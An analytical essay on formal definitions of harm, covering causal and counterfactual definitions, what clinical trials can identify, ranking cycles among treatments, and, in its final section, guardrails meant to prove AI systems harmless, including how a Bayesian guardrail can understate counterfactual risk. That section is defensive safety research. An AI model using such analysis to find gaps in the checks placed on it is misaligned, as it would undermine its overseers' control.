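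Richens and colleagues say that the theft was harmful whatever the friend did, and that a court might want to punish the thief in proportion to that harm. Their basic formula doesn't give this answer, because without the theft the friend would have given nothing and the man would still have had $100. To get it, they need the path-specific version, which leaves out the theft's effect on the friend. Beckers and colleagues reply that calling the theft harmful makes sense only if "harm" means something close to blame. They have a good case if the man never noticed the missing money. But if he went hungry for a week before his friend helped, he was harmed in a way that a model of only his final wealth leaves out.

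### Who chooses the baseline, the default and the path?

Beckers and colleagues mainly object that Richens and colleagues' definition leaves too much to the modeller, who chooses a baseline and may also choose causal paths, with no general rule for either. They point out that Richens and colleagues set out to answer whether an action caused harm, but answer only whether it caused harm relative to a chosen baseline. They also suspect that free choice of paths lets a modeller tailor the result.

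They illustrate the problem with a doctor who prescribes a standard, reliable medicine to a patient, who has a rare and terrible allergic reaction to it. The obvious baseline is what doctors normally do, which is to prescribe this medicine, so the formula gives zero harm even though the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that choosing a baseline does not mean calling it harmless, and that anyone who wants to know what the medicine did to the patient should compare it with no medicine. They treat the choices of baseline and paths as part of the question, since researchers who estimate causal effects have long specified both.

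They then make the same complaint about the default utility, which is also a free choice and, in their view, a riskier one, because no action can count as harmful if the person ends up at or above the default. Beckers and colleagues admit that they have no set method for choosing the default, but they see this flexibility as an advantage because it can represent real disagreements, such as whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain harms him. Each side therefore criticises the other's definition for a freedom it praises in its own. Beckers and colleagues' definition does have one advantage, since a default utility applies as easily to harm caused by a forest fire as to harm caused by a person. A fire has no standard course of action to serve as its baseline, although one could compare it with there being no fire.

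Using the same baseline in every case would remove some of this freedom. Immerman defends one such baseline, "doing nothing", in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*. But Johansson and Risberg object in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that this baseline fails when someone does several things at once.

### The cost of computing harm

Testing whether an act was an actual cause can require trying every set of facts that one might hold fixed. With 10 yes-or-no facts there are 1,024 sets, and with 50 there are about a quadrillion. Beckers and colleagues proved that deciding whether an act was harmful, on their definition, is DP-complete. DP-complete problems are at least as hard as any in the better-known class NP, and computer scientists believe they take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Calculating the amount of harm is also intractable in general.

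Richens and colleagues argue that this rules out most uses in machine learning, where actions and outcomes often vary continuously. They applied their own definition to a statistical model of aripiprazole, a drug whose dose can vary continuously, and derived an exact formula for its expected harm compared with a dose of zero. In that model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the benefit by 2% and the harm by 90%.

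Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to have few variables, so that a computer can check every possibility. They add that the calculation is quick with the but-for test, which they say is often sufficient. It is sufficient in many ordinary cases, but a designer who uses it no longer gets the more complicated test's answer about Batman's heart attack, and handling preemption was a main reason for using that test.

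### Identical models, opposite verdicts

A cleverer formula might handle each case so far, but Richens and colleagues also describe two cases that no formula of a certain kind can handle.

In the first case, Bob has $2 in his pocket. Alice, a thief, notices that a better thief, Eve, is about to take both dollars. Alice moves first and steals $1. Bob realises what has happened and calls for the police, so Eve gives up. In the second case, Eve has captured Bob and is going to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve and has no clear shot at her, but she can shoot Bob. She does, and he dies at once without pain.

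| | First case | Second case | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither woman acts | Bob keeps $2 | Bob lives | 2 |
| Alice acts | Bob has $1 | Bob dies painlessly | 1 |
| Only Eve acts | Bob has nothing | Bob dies under torture | 0 |

The equations are the same in both cases: Alice acts if Eve is present, Eve acts if she is present and Alice has not acted, and the table gives Bob's utility. Yet most people would say Alice harmed Bob by robbing him, while the philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg argue that in a case like the second she did not harm him.

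Any formula that takes only the causal model and the utilities as inputs receives the same inputs in both cases. It must therefore return the same answer, so one of the two intuitions has to be wrong.

The definitions above give the results the argument predicts. If all causal paths count, Alice's act left Bob at 1 instead of 0, so she did no harm in either case. If we leave out her effect on Eve, Bob would have been at 2, so she did a harm of 1 in both. If the default is 2, she did harm in both by Beckers and colleagues' definition. Their 2022 paper contains a third case with the same structure. A self-driving car swerves into a safety fence, injuring its driver, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him much more severely. They say that the swerve harmed the driver but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse, and that the manufacturer can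 use this to justify the swerve. By the same definition, the thief did not strictly harm Bob, and she could offer the same justification.

One objection to the argument is that the utilities don't match, since a dollar matters much less than a life. But we can raise the sums until Bob stands to lose everything he owns, and stealing half of it would still seem harmful. Another objection is that the equations misdescribe Alice, because a thief would have robbed Bob even without Eve there, whereas nobody would have shot him without Eve there. To meet this objection, we can make Alice a hesitant thief who steals only because a rival is about to get there first. A critic could keep adding detail to the models until they differ, and philosophers of causation disagree about how much detail can be added.

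The simplest response is to give up one of the intuitions. Someone who shares Beckers and colleagues' view that harm is not a moral notion can say that Alice harmed Bob both times and was justified in shooting him. This is consistent and probably the best option for anyone who wants a definition without extra inputs. But "harmful" then covers some acts that the victim would have begged for.

Anyone who wants to keep both intuitions needs another input. Richens and colleagues use the causal path. They leave out Alice's effect on Eve in the robbery but include it in the shooting, because Alice shot in order to prevent the torture. With the definition of Beckers and colleagues, one could instead set the default at $2 in the robbery and at a painless death in the shooting. Changing the baseline cannot distinguish these two cases as long as Alice has only two options and all paths count, because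 the theft scores zero whether it is compared with doing nothing or with itself. A change of baseline can distinguish other pairs. Richens and colleagues contrast Alice the friend, who keeps her golf clubs, with Alice the shop assistant, who refuses to hand over clubs that Bob has already paid for. The equations are identical, but handing over the clubs is a sensible baseline only in the shop. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping. A customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter but not a European one, because only the American default includes a tip.

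### Does another input resolve the conflict?

Like the fairness theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, this argument covers every formula of a certain kind, but its conclusion is easier to avoid. Adding an input would not get around their theorem, because it already lets a risk score use any information about a person. The argument about harm also depends on two intuitions that people can reject, whereas the conflict between calibration and balanced errors follows from arithmetic.

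Better knowledge could in principle end the conflict over fairness, because a perfect predictor would satisfy all of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. But the definitions of harm still disagree about the thief and the captive, even though we already know everything in the model, including what Eve would have done.

An extra input does more to resolve the conflict if people can choose it before they know which verdict it will produce. Sometimes the situation determines the choice. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) adapts the formula of Richens and colleagues to software that helps a human expert classify things. The natural baseline is the expert working alone, so the software does harm only when the expert would have been right without it. A contract, a clinical guideline or a tipping custom can also determine the input. In such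 cases the input resolves the conflict because there is an independent reason to choose it.

In other cases the disagreement moves to an input of the definition, such as the default utility against which harm is measured. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who can keep a patient stable on medication, with a utility of 0.5, or operate. Suppose the operation cures 90% of patients, giving them a utility of 1, and kills the rest. If the default is full health, their formula gives an expected harm of 0.45 for the medication and 0.05 for the operation. (They print figures equivalent to 0.5 and 0.1, but the order is the same.) If the patient has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the expected harm is zero for the medication and still 0.05 for the operation. A doctor who wants to do the least harm should operate in the first case but not in the second, although the facts about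 the treatments are the same. She wanted help deciding whether this patient should settle for being stable, but she has to decide that herself to choose the default.

Researchers who study causation have faced the same difficulty. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) adds a ranking of how normal different situations are, partly to separate cases that have the same causal structure. It also uses the ranking to explain how people who agree on a case's structure can disagree about what caused the outcome, since they may disagree about what is normal.

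Richens and colleagues' explanation of the captive case suggests a general rule for choosing the input, which is to include a causal path if the agent acted for the sake of its effects. This rule gives the intuitive answer for both the thief and the captive. But if Alice stole the dollar purely to spite Eve, the rule would include the effect on Eve and imply that there was no harm, which is at least debatable. The rule also makes harm depend on the agent's motives, so it can't be applied to forest fires, and it could give different verdicts on two people who did the same thing to Bob for different reasons.

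## Can harm to individuals be measured and ranked consistently?

The definitions in the last section work only if someone supplies a causal model, and doctors rarely have one they trust. They have clinical trials, which show how many patients survive on each treatment but not what would have happened to the same patient on another. Statisticians disagree about whether trials can measure harm to individuals, and about whether a doctor who tries to minimise it will make consistent choices.

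### Harm to a patient and harm to her prospects

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast counterfactual harm, which depends on how the same patient would have done untreated, with interventionist harm. Interventionist harm occurs when treatment lowers expected utility for patients who share the treated patient's relevant features, written L:

E(utility if treated | L) < E(utility if untreated | L)

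Relevant features are facts that doctors can check before treatment, for patients where they already know which option is better on average.

Either kind of harm can occur without the other. The drug that kills patients with an undetectable allergy does counterfactual harm to an allergic patient who would have recovered untreated. It does her no interventionist harm, because it raises survival from 50% to 80% among people who looked like her beforehand. A drug that lowers survival from 80% to 50% does interventionist harm to every patient who takes it, including those who recover. Whether a treatment does interventionist harm also depends on medical knowledge, so once a test can detect the allergy, giving the first drug to a patient who tests positive becomes interventionist harm.

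Sarvet and Stensrud defend the interventionist definition by appealing to medical ethics. In a standard textbook, Beauchamp and Childress extend "do no harm" to imposing risks on patients, and hold that doctors meet this duty by taking due care. Suppose trials find that two treatments have the same death rate. A doctor who picks either one takes due care, even if some of her patients die who would have lived on the other. So the duty can't require doctors to avoid counterfactual harm. This is a good argument about what doctors owe their patients, but it is less convincing about whether patients are harmed, because a sensible prescription can still kill someone, and most people would call that harm.

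### What trials leave open

Suppose a trial finds that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment. Let h be the number in every 100 who would live untreated but die if treated. Then 50 − h live either way, 30 + h live only if treated, and 20 − h die either way. None of these numbers can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 20.

| Patients in every 100 | h = 0 | h = 10 | h = 20 |
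|---|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Saved by the treatment | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Killed by the treatment | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 | 0 |

All three columns produce the same trial results. A larger trial would measure the 50% and the 80% more precisely but would not reduce the uncertainty about h. Autopsies would help a little by showing how many treated patients died of an allergic reaction, but they would not show how many of those patients would have recovered without treatment.

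Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if data from an ideal experiment would determine it without untestable assumptions. The two survival rates are identifiable, and so is interventionist harm. The number of patients the treatment kills is identifiable only if everybody or nobody survives under one of the two options.

### When the unknown number matters

A doctor can sometimes decide without knowing h. Let g stand for the gain in utility from treating a patient of a given type, and write h as a share instead of a number per hundred. Adding up the gains over the four types gives an expected gain of

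0.3 g(saved) + 0.5 g(live either way) + 0.2 g(die either way) + h × [g(saved) + g(killed) − g(live either way) − g(die either way)]

The trial determines everything except h. The doctor can therefore calculate the expected gain from trial data, whatever h is, only if the bracket is zero:

g(saved) + g(killed) = g(live either way) + g(die either way)

Ang Li and Judea Pearl named this condition gain equality. It holds if survival counts as 1 and death as 0, because the four gains are then 1, −1, 0 and 0. It still holds if the treatment has side effects that lower every patient's gain by the same amount.

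It fails as soon as harm counts for more than an equal benefit. Some statisticians interpret "first, do no harm" in this way, so that killing a patient with a drug is worse than letting one die by withholding it. If a death from the treatment counts w times as much as a life saved, the bracket becomes 1 − w and the expected gain is

0.3 − (w − 1) × h

If w is 2.5 or less, the expected gain from treating is never negative, even if h is 20%. If w is 3, the expected gain could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3, and no trial can determine whether the doctor should treat.

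She could then choose the option with the smaller worst-case loss. If w is 3, the loss from treating is at most 0.1 compared with the better choice, while the loss from withholding treatment could be 0.3, so by this rule she should treat. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that this departs from classical decision theory, which maximises expected utility. The decision also depends on the most extreme values consistent with the data, however unlikely they are.

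### Objectives based on outcomes alone

The same gap affects automated systems that learn from outcomes. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They consider systems that maximise the average of a score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. They prove that for any such score, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the system choose strictly harmful actions, even if it could retrain afterwards. The theorem assumes that there are at least two actions besides the baseline, and that the best outcome of each action is better for the user than the worst outcome of any other.

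Their two treatments, which each save 80% of patients, show why. Treatment 1 sometimes fails to work, while treatment 2 sometimes kills people who would have recovered. A designer could steer the system away from treatment 2 by giving a lower score to deaths that follow it. But if the treatments swap roles in a new population, each still saves 80%, so the average scores stay the same and the system keeps choosing treatment 1, which is now the one that kills. If the score had favoured treatment 2 instead, the system would have chosen the treatment that kills in the original population.

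The theorem as stated overlooks one exception. A system that always takes the baseline action never does harm compared with that baseline, but it has nothing to learn.

Penalising risk doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of about $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. The trade cannot leave her worse off, but an assistant that maximises average return minus a penalty for variance never makes it. If the penalty is small, changing the size of the investment scores better, and if it is large, cancelling does. The objective penalises swings in the market even though the assistant did not cause them.

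Richens and colleagues conclude that a system needs counterfactual reasoning to avoid harm reliably. Their theorem establishes what a harm-averse objective must depend on, but not how a system can get that information. Trials in the two populations would give identical results, so even a system that reasons about counterfactuals could not use trial data to tell the populations apart. It would need other evidence about how the drugs work.

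### Do doctors need counterfactuals to detect harm?

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl objected to Sarvet and Stensrud's article with an example in which, they argued, only counterfactual reasoning reveals that a treatment is dangerous. Sarvet and Stensrud reanalysed it in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024). In the example, some men with a deadly disease take part in a trial, while others from the same population choose whether to take the treatment. The figures below follow from those in the rejoinder.

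In the trial, 49% of treated men survive, compared with 21% of untreated men, so the treatment appears to help. Among men who decide for themselves, 70% take the treatment and 70% of those survive, which is 49 of every 100 men. This matches the survival rate among men treated at random in the trial, so the men who would choose treatment account for all the survivors. Men who would avoid the treatment must therefore all die if they receive it. The same reasoning applied to untreated men completes the table.

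| Survivors in every 100 men | The 70 who would choose treatment | The 30 who would avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| If all are treated | 49 | 0 |
| If none are treated | 0 | 21 |

Out of every 100 men, the treatment would therefore kill 21 who would have lived without it. The trial alone could not establish this, because its results are also consistent with the treatment killing nobody.

Sarvet and Stensrud reply that Mueller and Pearl used the extra data only in the counterfactual analysis. A doctor can ask a man whether he would choose the treatment, so the interventionist analysis can use that feature too. Among men who would avoid the treatment, it raises the death rate from 30% to 100%, which is interventionist harm. The doctor can therefore also learn from this analysis whom not to treat. For yes-or-no treatments and outcomes, Sarvet and Stensrud prove that trial data establish some counterfactual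 harm exactly when they establish interventionist harm. The same holds after adding data on people's own choices, if the interventionist looks separately at those who would and would not choose the treatment.

This answers the objection as Mueller and Pearl posed it, but Sarvet and Stensrud go too far in concluding that counterfactual logic is "entirely unnecessary" for determining harm. Their result concerns whether the data prove that any harm exists. In the trial with survival rates of 50% and 80%, neither approach proves harm, yet the treatment may be killing 20 patients in every 100. A doctor who gives more weight to deaths caused by the treatment than to lives saved still needs to know how many deaths it causes.

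### Three tuberculosis treatments that run in a circle

Even a doctor who knew exactly how every patient would respond could have trouble ranking treatments by harm. In *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), Sawant and Stensrud imagine patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. The doctor can leave them untreated or prescribe strong or weak antibiotics. The outcomes, from worst to best, have the following probabilities.

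| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | | |
| 2. Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | | 1/2 | |
| 3. Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | | | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | | |
| 5. Cure with side effects | | 1/2 | |
| 6. Cure without side effects | | | 1/6 |

The doctor compares each new treatment with the current one and switches if it is at least as likely to help a patient as to harm them. The doctor starts with no treatment. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, all of whom do better than they would have untreated. Anyone who would have died untreated also does better. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients therefore benefit, so the doctor switches to strong antibiotics.

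She then considers weak antibiotics. Both of their possible outcomes are better than tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics, so the half of patients who would have developed it do better on weak ones. Again between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients benefit, so she switches. But five-sixths of patients would have kept a latent infection if untreated, and five-sixths develop resistant tuberculosis on weak antibiotics. These groups must share at least 5/6 + 5/6 − 1, or 2/3, of all patients, and everyone in both groups would have been better off untreated. The doctor has minimised the chance of harm at each step, yet her final choice harms at least two-thirds of patients compared with no treatment, where she started.

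The same thing can happen in majority voting. The paper's appendix gives one way that six typical patients might respond, consistent with the probabilities above. A misprinted outcome has been corrected here, and the numbers refer to the outcomes in the previous table.

| Patients | No treatment | Strong | Weak | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | weak, strong, none |
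| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | weak, strong, none |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | strong, none, weak |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | none, weak, strong |

If each patient voted for the treatment that would be better for her, strong antibiotics would beat no treatment by four votes to two, weak antibiotics would beat strong ones by four to two, and no treatment would beat weak antibiotics by four to two. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, in which the majority's preferences are circular even though each voter's are consistent.

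A vote records which option someone prefers but not how strongly. The chance of harm similarly leaves out how much better or worse an outcome is, so escaping death counts the same as escaping some nausea. Sawant and Stensrud identify this omission as the cause of the cycle. If we use the numbers 1 to 6 as utilities, each of the three switches makes four patients better off by 1 and two worse off by 2. The gains and losses cancel, and all three options have an average utility of 3.5.

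Ranking treatments by interventionist harm is always consistent, because it compares average utilities, which are numbers and so cannot form a cycle. But the order depends on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud show that strong antibiotics rank first if both kinds of cure are much better than any form of tuberculosis, while giving no treatment ranks first if latent tuberculosis is almost as good as a cure. They add that suitable utilities can produce any order of the three options, even if the ranking of the outcomes stays the same.

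The cycle also requires a baseline that moves. If the doctor always compared treatments with no treatment, the chance of harm in the table of six patients would be 0 for no treatment, 1/3 for strong antibiotics and 2/3 for weak ones, which is a consistent ranking. But the baseline in medicine often moves, because a successful new drug can become the standard against which researchers test the next one. Counting harm more heavily than benefit doesn't restore a consistent ranking. If harm counts more than twice as much, the doctor in the table's example keeps whichever treatment she started with.

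No such cycle can occur if the only outcomes are survival and death. The chance of benefit minus the chance of harm then equals the difference between two survival rates, and survival rates can always be ranked from lowest to highest.

### Russian roulette

Even with two options and two outcomes, counting harm more heavily than benefit can produce strange advice. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil published an example in 2025, which Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, examine in detail. Someone forced to play Russian roulette can choose a gun that kills with probability 1/6 or one that kills with probability 1/7. Assume that what would happen with one gun is independent of what would happen with the other. Out of 42 players, on average:

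| | Would live with the 1/7 gun | Would die with the 1/7 gun |
|---|---|---|
| Would live with the 1/6 gun | 30 | 5 |
| Would die with the 1/6 gun | 6 | 1 |

Choosing the 1/7 gun instead of the 1/6 gun saves six players and kills five. Gelman and Mikhaeil consider a utility that gives half a point for each player saved by choosing the 1/7 gun and a full point for each player saved by choosing the 1/6 gun. This amounts to treating the 1/6 gun as the baseline and counting harm twice as much as benefit. The 1/7 gun's advantage is then

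0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21

so a player who follows this rule picks the deadlier gun.

The result depends on assuming that the two guns' outcomes are independent. If everyone who would survive the 1/6 gun would also survive the 1/7 gun, choosing the 1/7 gun would save one player in 42 and kill nobody, and the rule would recommend it. No experiment can show which assumption is right, and there may be no fact about what would have happened with the gun that nobody fired.

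Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that such utilities violate the axioms of classical decision theory and could turn a person into a money pump, someone who pays for a series of exchanges and ends up back with his original option. They propose comparing each person's chances of survival instead of the outcomes. This comparison favors the 1/7 gun, which offers the better chance.

Koch and colleagues object that there is more than one way to do this. If y₆ and y₇ are 1 for survival and 0 for death with each gun, one can also write the original difference in utility as

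0.5 × (1 − y₆) × y₇ − y₆ × (1 − y₇)

Replacing the outcomes in this formula with the survival chances, 5/6 and 6/7, gives −1/21 again, so the deadlier gun ranks higher. This formula and Gelman and Mikhaeil's give the same result whenever the outcomes are definite, so the original utility provides no basis for choosing between them.

### Which axioms hold, and for what?

The four axioms in dispute come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that a person's preferences satisfy them exactly when she acts as if she is maximising expected utility. Completeness means that she can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Independence means that if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when both are combined with the same chance of C. Continuity means that no option is so good or bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs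 everything else.

Koch and colleagues apply the axioms to full descriptions of what happened, which include the action, its outcome, and the outcomes every other action would have had. Maximising expected counterfactual utility is then ordinary utility maximisation over longer descriptions, so it satisfies all four axioms. Some of the axioms can fail if the descriptions include only the realised outcomes.

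Russian roulette violates independence in this way. If we look only at survival, the 1/7 gun is equivalent to a one-in-seven chance of facing no gun and a six-in-seven chance of facing the 1/6 gun, since 1/7 + 6/7 × 5/6 = 6/7. By independence, someone who prefers no gun to the 1/6 gun should also prefer the 1/7 gun to the 1/6 gun, but the harm-averse player doesn't. In the longer descriptions, the 1/7 gun and the mixture involve different actions, so they are not equivalent and no axiom is violated.

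The tuberculosis cycle disappears for a similar reason. "Weak antibiotics when the alternative was strong ones" and "weak antibiotics when the alternative was nothing" now count as different options, so the doctor's chain of preferences never returns to the option it started from.

This is correct, but any cycle disappears if we describe the options finely enough, and the doctor still has to choose one treatment for her patient. To make that choice, Koch and colleagues suggest evaluating all three options together, with one utility that depends on all three outcomes. Each treatment then gets a single number, so there can be no cycle. For example, a treatment could score one point for each alternative that would have been worse for the patient. In the table of six patients, the three options tie with an average score of 1.

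The drawback is that an option nobody chooses can affect the ranking of the others. If the manufacturer withdraws weak antibiotics, strong antibiotics score 2/3 and no treatment scores 1/3, so they no longer tie. Elections that award points based on how high each voter ranks a candidate have the same weakness, since a losing candidate who drops out can change the winner. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They also concede that independence and continuity can still fail for realized outcomes under this approach.

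They also argue that the roulette rule is not absurd in itself. Suppose that 5/6 of arrestees avoid a new arrest if a judge releases them without conditions, and 6/7 do if she sets cash bail, which can lead to detention. Under the same independence assumption, bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of arrestees and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm done by state coercion than to the crimes it prevents, and release the arrestees without conditions.

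The comparison works because the state needs a justification for restricting someone's freedom, which is a good reason to treat release as the baseline. There is no similar reason to treat the 1/6 gun as the baseline. But the example doesn't show that the judge needs counterfactuals. She would reach the same decision by looking only at rearrest rates and subtracting a fixed amount for imposing bail, as long as that amount was more than 1/42 of the value of preventing an arrest. The 12% also comes entirely from assuming independence. If mostly the same people are likely to be arrested again with or without bail, bail may cause hardly any new arrests.

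### What additivity buys

A doctor or judge can take unchosen options into account and still learn what she needs from trials if her utility is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of only one option. An additive utility can't give extra weight to particular combinations of outcomes in the same person. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove that ideal trial data can determine which policy is better, in every possible population, if and only if the utility is additive. (The utility may also include a term that is the same whatever the decision, because that term can't affect the comparison.) Gain equality is this condition for two options and two outcomes.

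Koch and Imai show that when there are only two options, any additive utility ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary utility based on realized outcomes. A doctor choosing between a drug and no drug can therefore give extra weight to killing a patient, in which case no trial can always determine which option she should choose, or she can use a rule that ranks policies the same way as one that ignores what would have happened otherwise.

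With three options, additivity allows more. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release an arrestee, supervise him or detain him, and who regrets being harsher than necessary. The numbers here are invented. A crime adds 1 to the judge's loss, supervision 0.1 and detention 0.2. Supervising someone adds a further 0.1 if he would have committed no crime when released. Detaining someone adds a further 0.5 if he would have committed no crime when released, and 0.1 if he would have committed none under supervision. In both town A and town B, 70% of supervised arrestees and all detained ones commit no crime. Among those released, 50% commit no crime in town A and 20% in town B.

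| Expected loss | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Supervision | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Detention | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The judge should supervise arrestees in town A and detain them in town B. No rule based on realized outcomes could recommend different options for the two towns, because each option has the same results in both. Yet the judge needs only the crime rate under each option, which a trial could provide.

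But additive utilities can't account for counterfactual harm, which depends on two outcomes for the same person. To say that a drug killed someone is to say that she died after taking it and would have lived without it, and an additive utility cannot give that combination any special weight. One way around this is to assume that the treatment never makes anyone worse off. Koch and Imai show that under an assumption of this kind, every counterfactual utility for yes-or-no outcomes becomes additive. A doctor who worries that a drug might kill some patients can't reasonably make this assumption, because it rules out those deaths from the start.

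### Harm across many people

The statisticians' debate is about harm to one patient at a time, as Beckers and colleagues point out, whereas health policy affects whole populations. In one hypothetical case, a disease will kill ten people in a population of a million. A vaccine would protect everybody from it but kill one person with a rare allergy that no test can detect. The vaccine lowers everyone's risk of death from ten in a million to one in a million, so it does no interventionist harm to anyone. Yet it will kill someone who would almost certainly have lived without it. A rule against harming anybody would therefore forbid a vaccine that every person has reason to want.

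Such a rule also depends on the size of the population, even when each person's risk is the same. If a policy gives each person an independent one-in-a-million chance of being harmed, the chance that it harms at least one person is 0.1% in a population of a thousand and more than 99% in a population of five million.

Suppose a vaccine saves ten people and kills one. If we weigh harms against benefits, with no vaccine as the baseline, the vaccine is acceptable unless harm counts more than ten times as much as benefit. By Beckers and colleagues' definition, with being alive as the default, vaccinating harms one person and not vaccinating harms ten, so vaccinating does less harm.

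A policy certain to kill one particular person and a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n risk of death both have an expected harm of one death, but many people find the first much worse. *Quantifying Harm* therefore makes two adjustments rather than simply adding up expected harms. It replaces each probability with a weighted one, because people sometimes exaggerate small risks and sometimes ignore them. After adding up the results for everyone, it adds a penalty if the average harm in some group exceeds the average for the whole population by more than a set amount. The modeller has to list these groups in advance.

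Beckers and colleagues apply the probability weights to a puzzle by Norcross. Most people think one early death is worse than five million moderate headaches. They also think a moderate headache is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people take such a risk when they drive to the pharmacy for headache pills. So five million headaches seem worse than five million people each taking that risk. But if a poisonous gas exposed five million people to the same risk, that would seem worse than one death, which makes the judgments circular. Beckers and colleagues reply that the judgments are not circular because the two risks are different items in the comparison: people treat the familiar risk of driving as practically zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas.

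That is a plausible account of how people react, but a doubtful guide to policy, because about five people will die in either case. Ignoring small probabilities also makes the total harm depend on how the modeller divides up the risk. If each car trip carries a one-in-a-million chance of death, the weighted harm of every trip may be zero, yet two trips a day for 70 years carry a risk of about 5%, which is too large to ignore. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers must consider how people ought to treat small risks as well as how they do.

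In another well-known case, a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Beckers and colleagues set the default at each person's current state of health and conclude that killing Billy harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody. This conclusion holds only if the patients' default already includes dying of their illnesses. If their default is staying alive, the hospital's refusal causes five people to fall below it, and killing Billy does less total harm.

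The group penalty can protect Billy even then, if the modeller includes very small groups and makes the penalty large enough. Billy counts as a group of one and is certain to die, while the average harm across everyone is far lower. But the five patients can also count as a group, and if they are certain to die when the hospital refuses, the penalty applies to refusing as well. The two penalties then cancel out, which leaves a comparison of five deaths against one.

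The vaccine incurs no penalty while nobody can tell who has the allergy, because everyone has the same small expected harm. If a new test identified the allergic person and the authorities vaccinated her anyway, she would become a group of one facing certain death, and the penalty would apply. The same number of people would die in both cases, but the penalty depends on what the authorities knew beforehand. That knowledge also determines whether vaccinating her counts as interventionist harm.

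## What would have to be settled before an AI system could be proved harmless?

A developer who wants to prove an AI system harmless has to choose a measure of harm in advance, because the proof covers every case at once, whereas a doctor can choose a measure to suit each patient. Current proposals for such proofs mostly leave this choice to somebody else.

### Where the definition enters a proof

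*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

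One specification they consider is that the system never takes an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed. This would require formal definitions of harm and causation, which they concede are not easy to give in general. They cite a theoretical proposal by Beckers and colleagues (Joseph Halpern is an author of both papers). They want society to set the acceptable level of risk, ideally through collective deliberation. They also suggest using several specifications together, because a single adequate one is hard to write.

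In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out the mathematics of one kind of verifier, a guardrail that blocks an AI's proposed action if the risk of harm is too high. They represent harm as a variable H, which is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. They deliberately leave open what makes H equal to 1, so that a user can use any yes-or-no definition.

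The difficulty they address is that nobody knows the true risk. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. A guardrail that uses the highest risk any member predicts cannot underestimate the danger, but it may block almost everything because of one far-fetched theory. They therefore weight each theory by how probable it is given the data, and use the theory with the largest value of

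P(theory | data) × P(H = 1 | action, theory)

They prove that the risk under this theory is at least as high as the true risk if the candidates include the correct theory and there are enough independent observations from an unchanging source.

The proof also assumes that no two theories predict exactly the same data, which may not hold for counterfactual harm. For the treatment that raises survival from 50% to 80%, one theory might be that, in every 100 patients, it kills 5 who would have lived untreated, and another that it kills 20. Both theories predict the same trial data, so their relative probabilities never change. If the guardrail starts with 90% confidence in the first theory, but the second is true, the products of confidence and risk are 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The guardrail therefore uses the first theory and reports a risk of 5% when the true figure is 20%.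 The guarantee can cover deaths, which are observable, but it does not automatically cover deaths that would not otherwise have happened.

A more recent design, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), uses withholding the answer as the baseline. Its guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm above that baseline by a set amount or more. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm, so the rule limits the factor by which an answer can multiply the odds. If the guardrail withholds any answer that would at least double the odds, an answer it allows may raise the risk from one in a million to almost two in a million, or from 50% to almost 67%.

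According to the paper, H "does not need to be perfect", because the choice of H affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system, not how developers train the underlying predictor. But the theorems limit only the probability of H, so they guarantee nothing about any harm that H leaves out.

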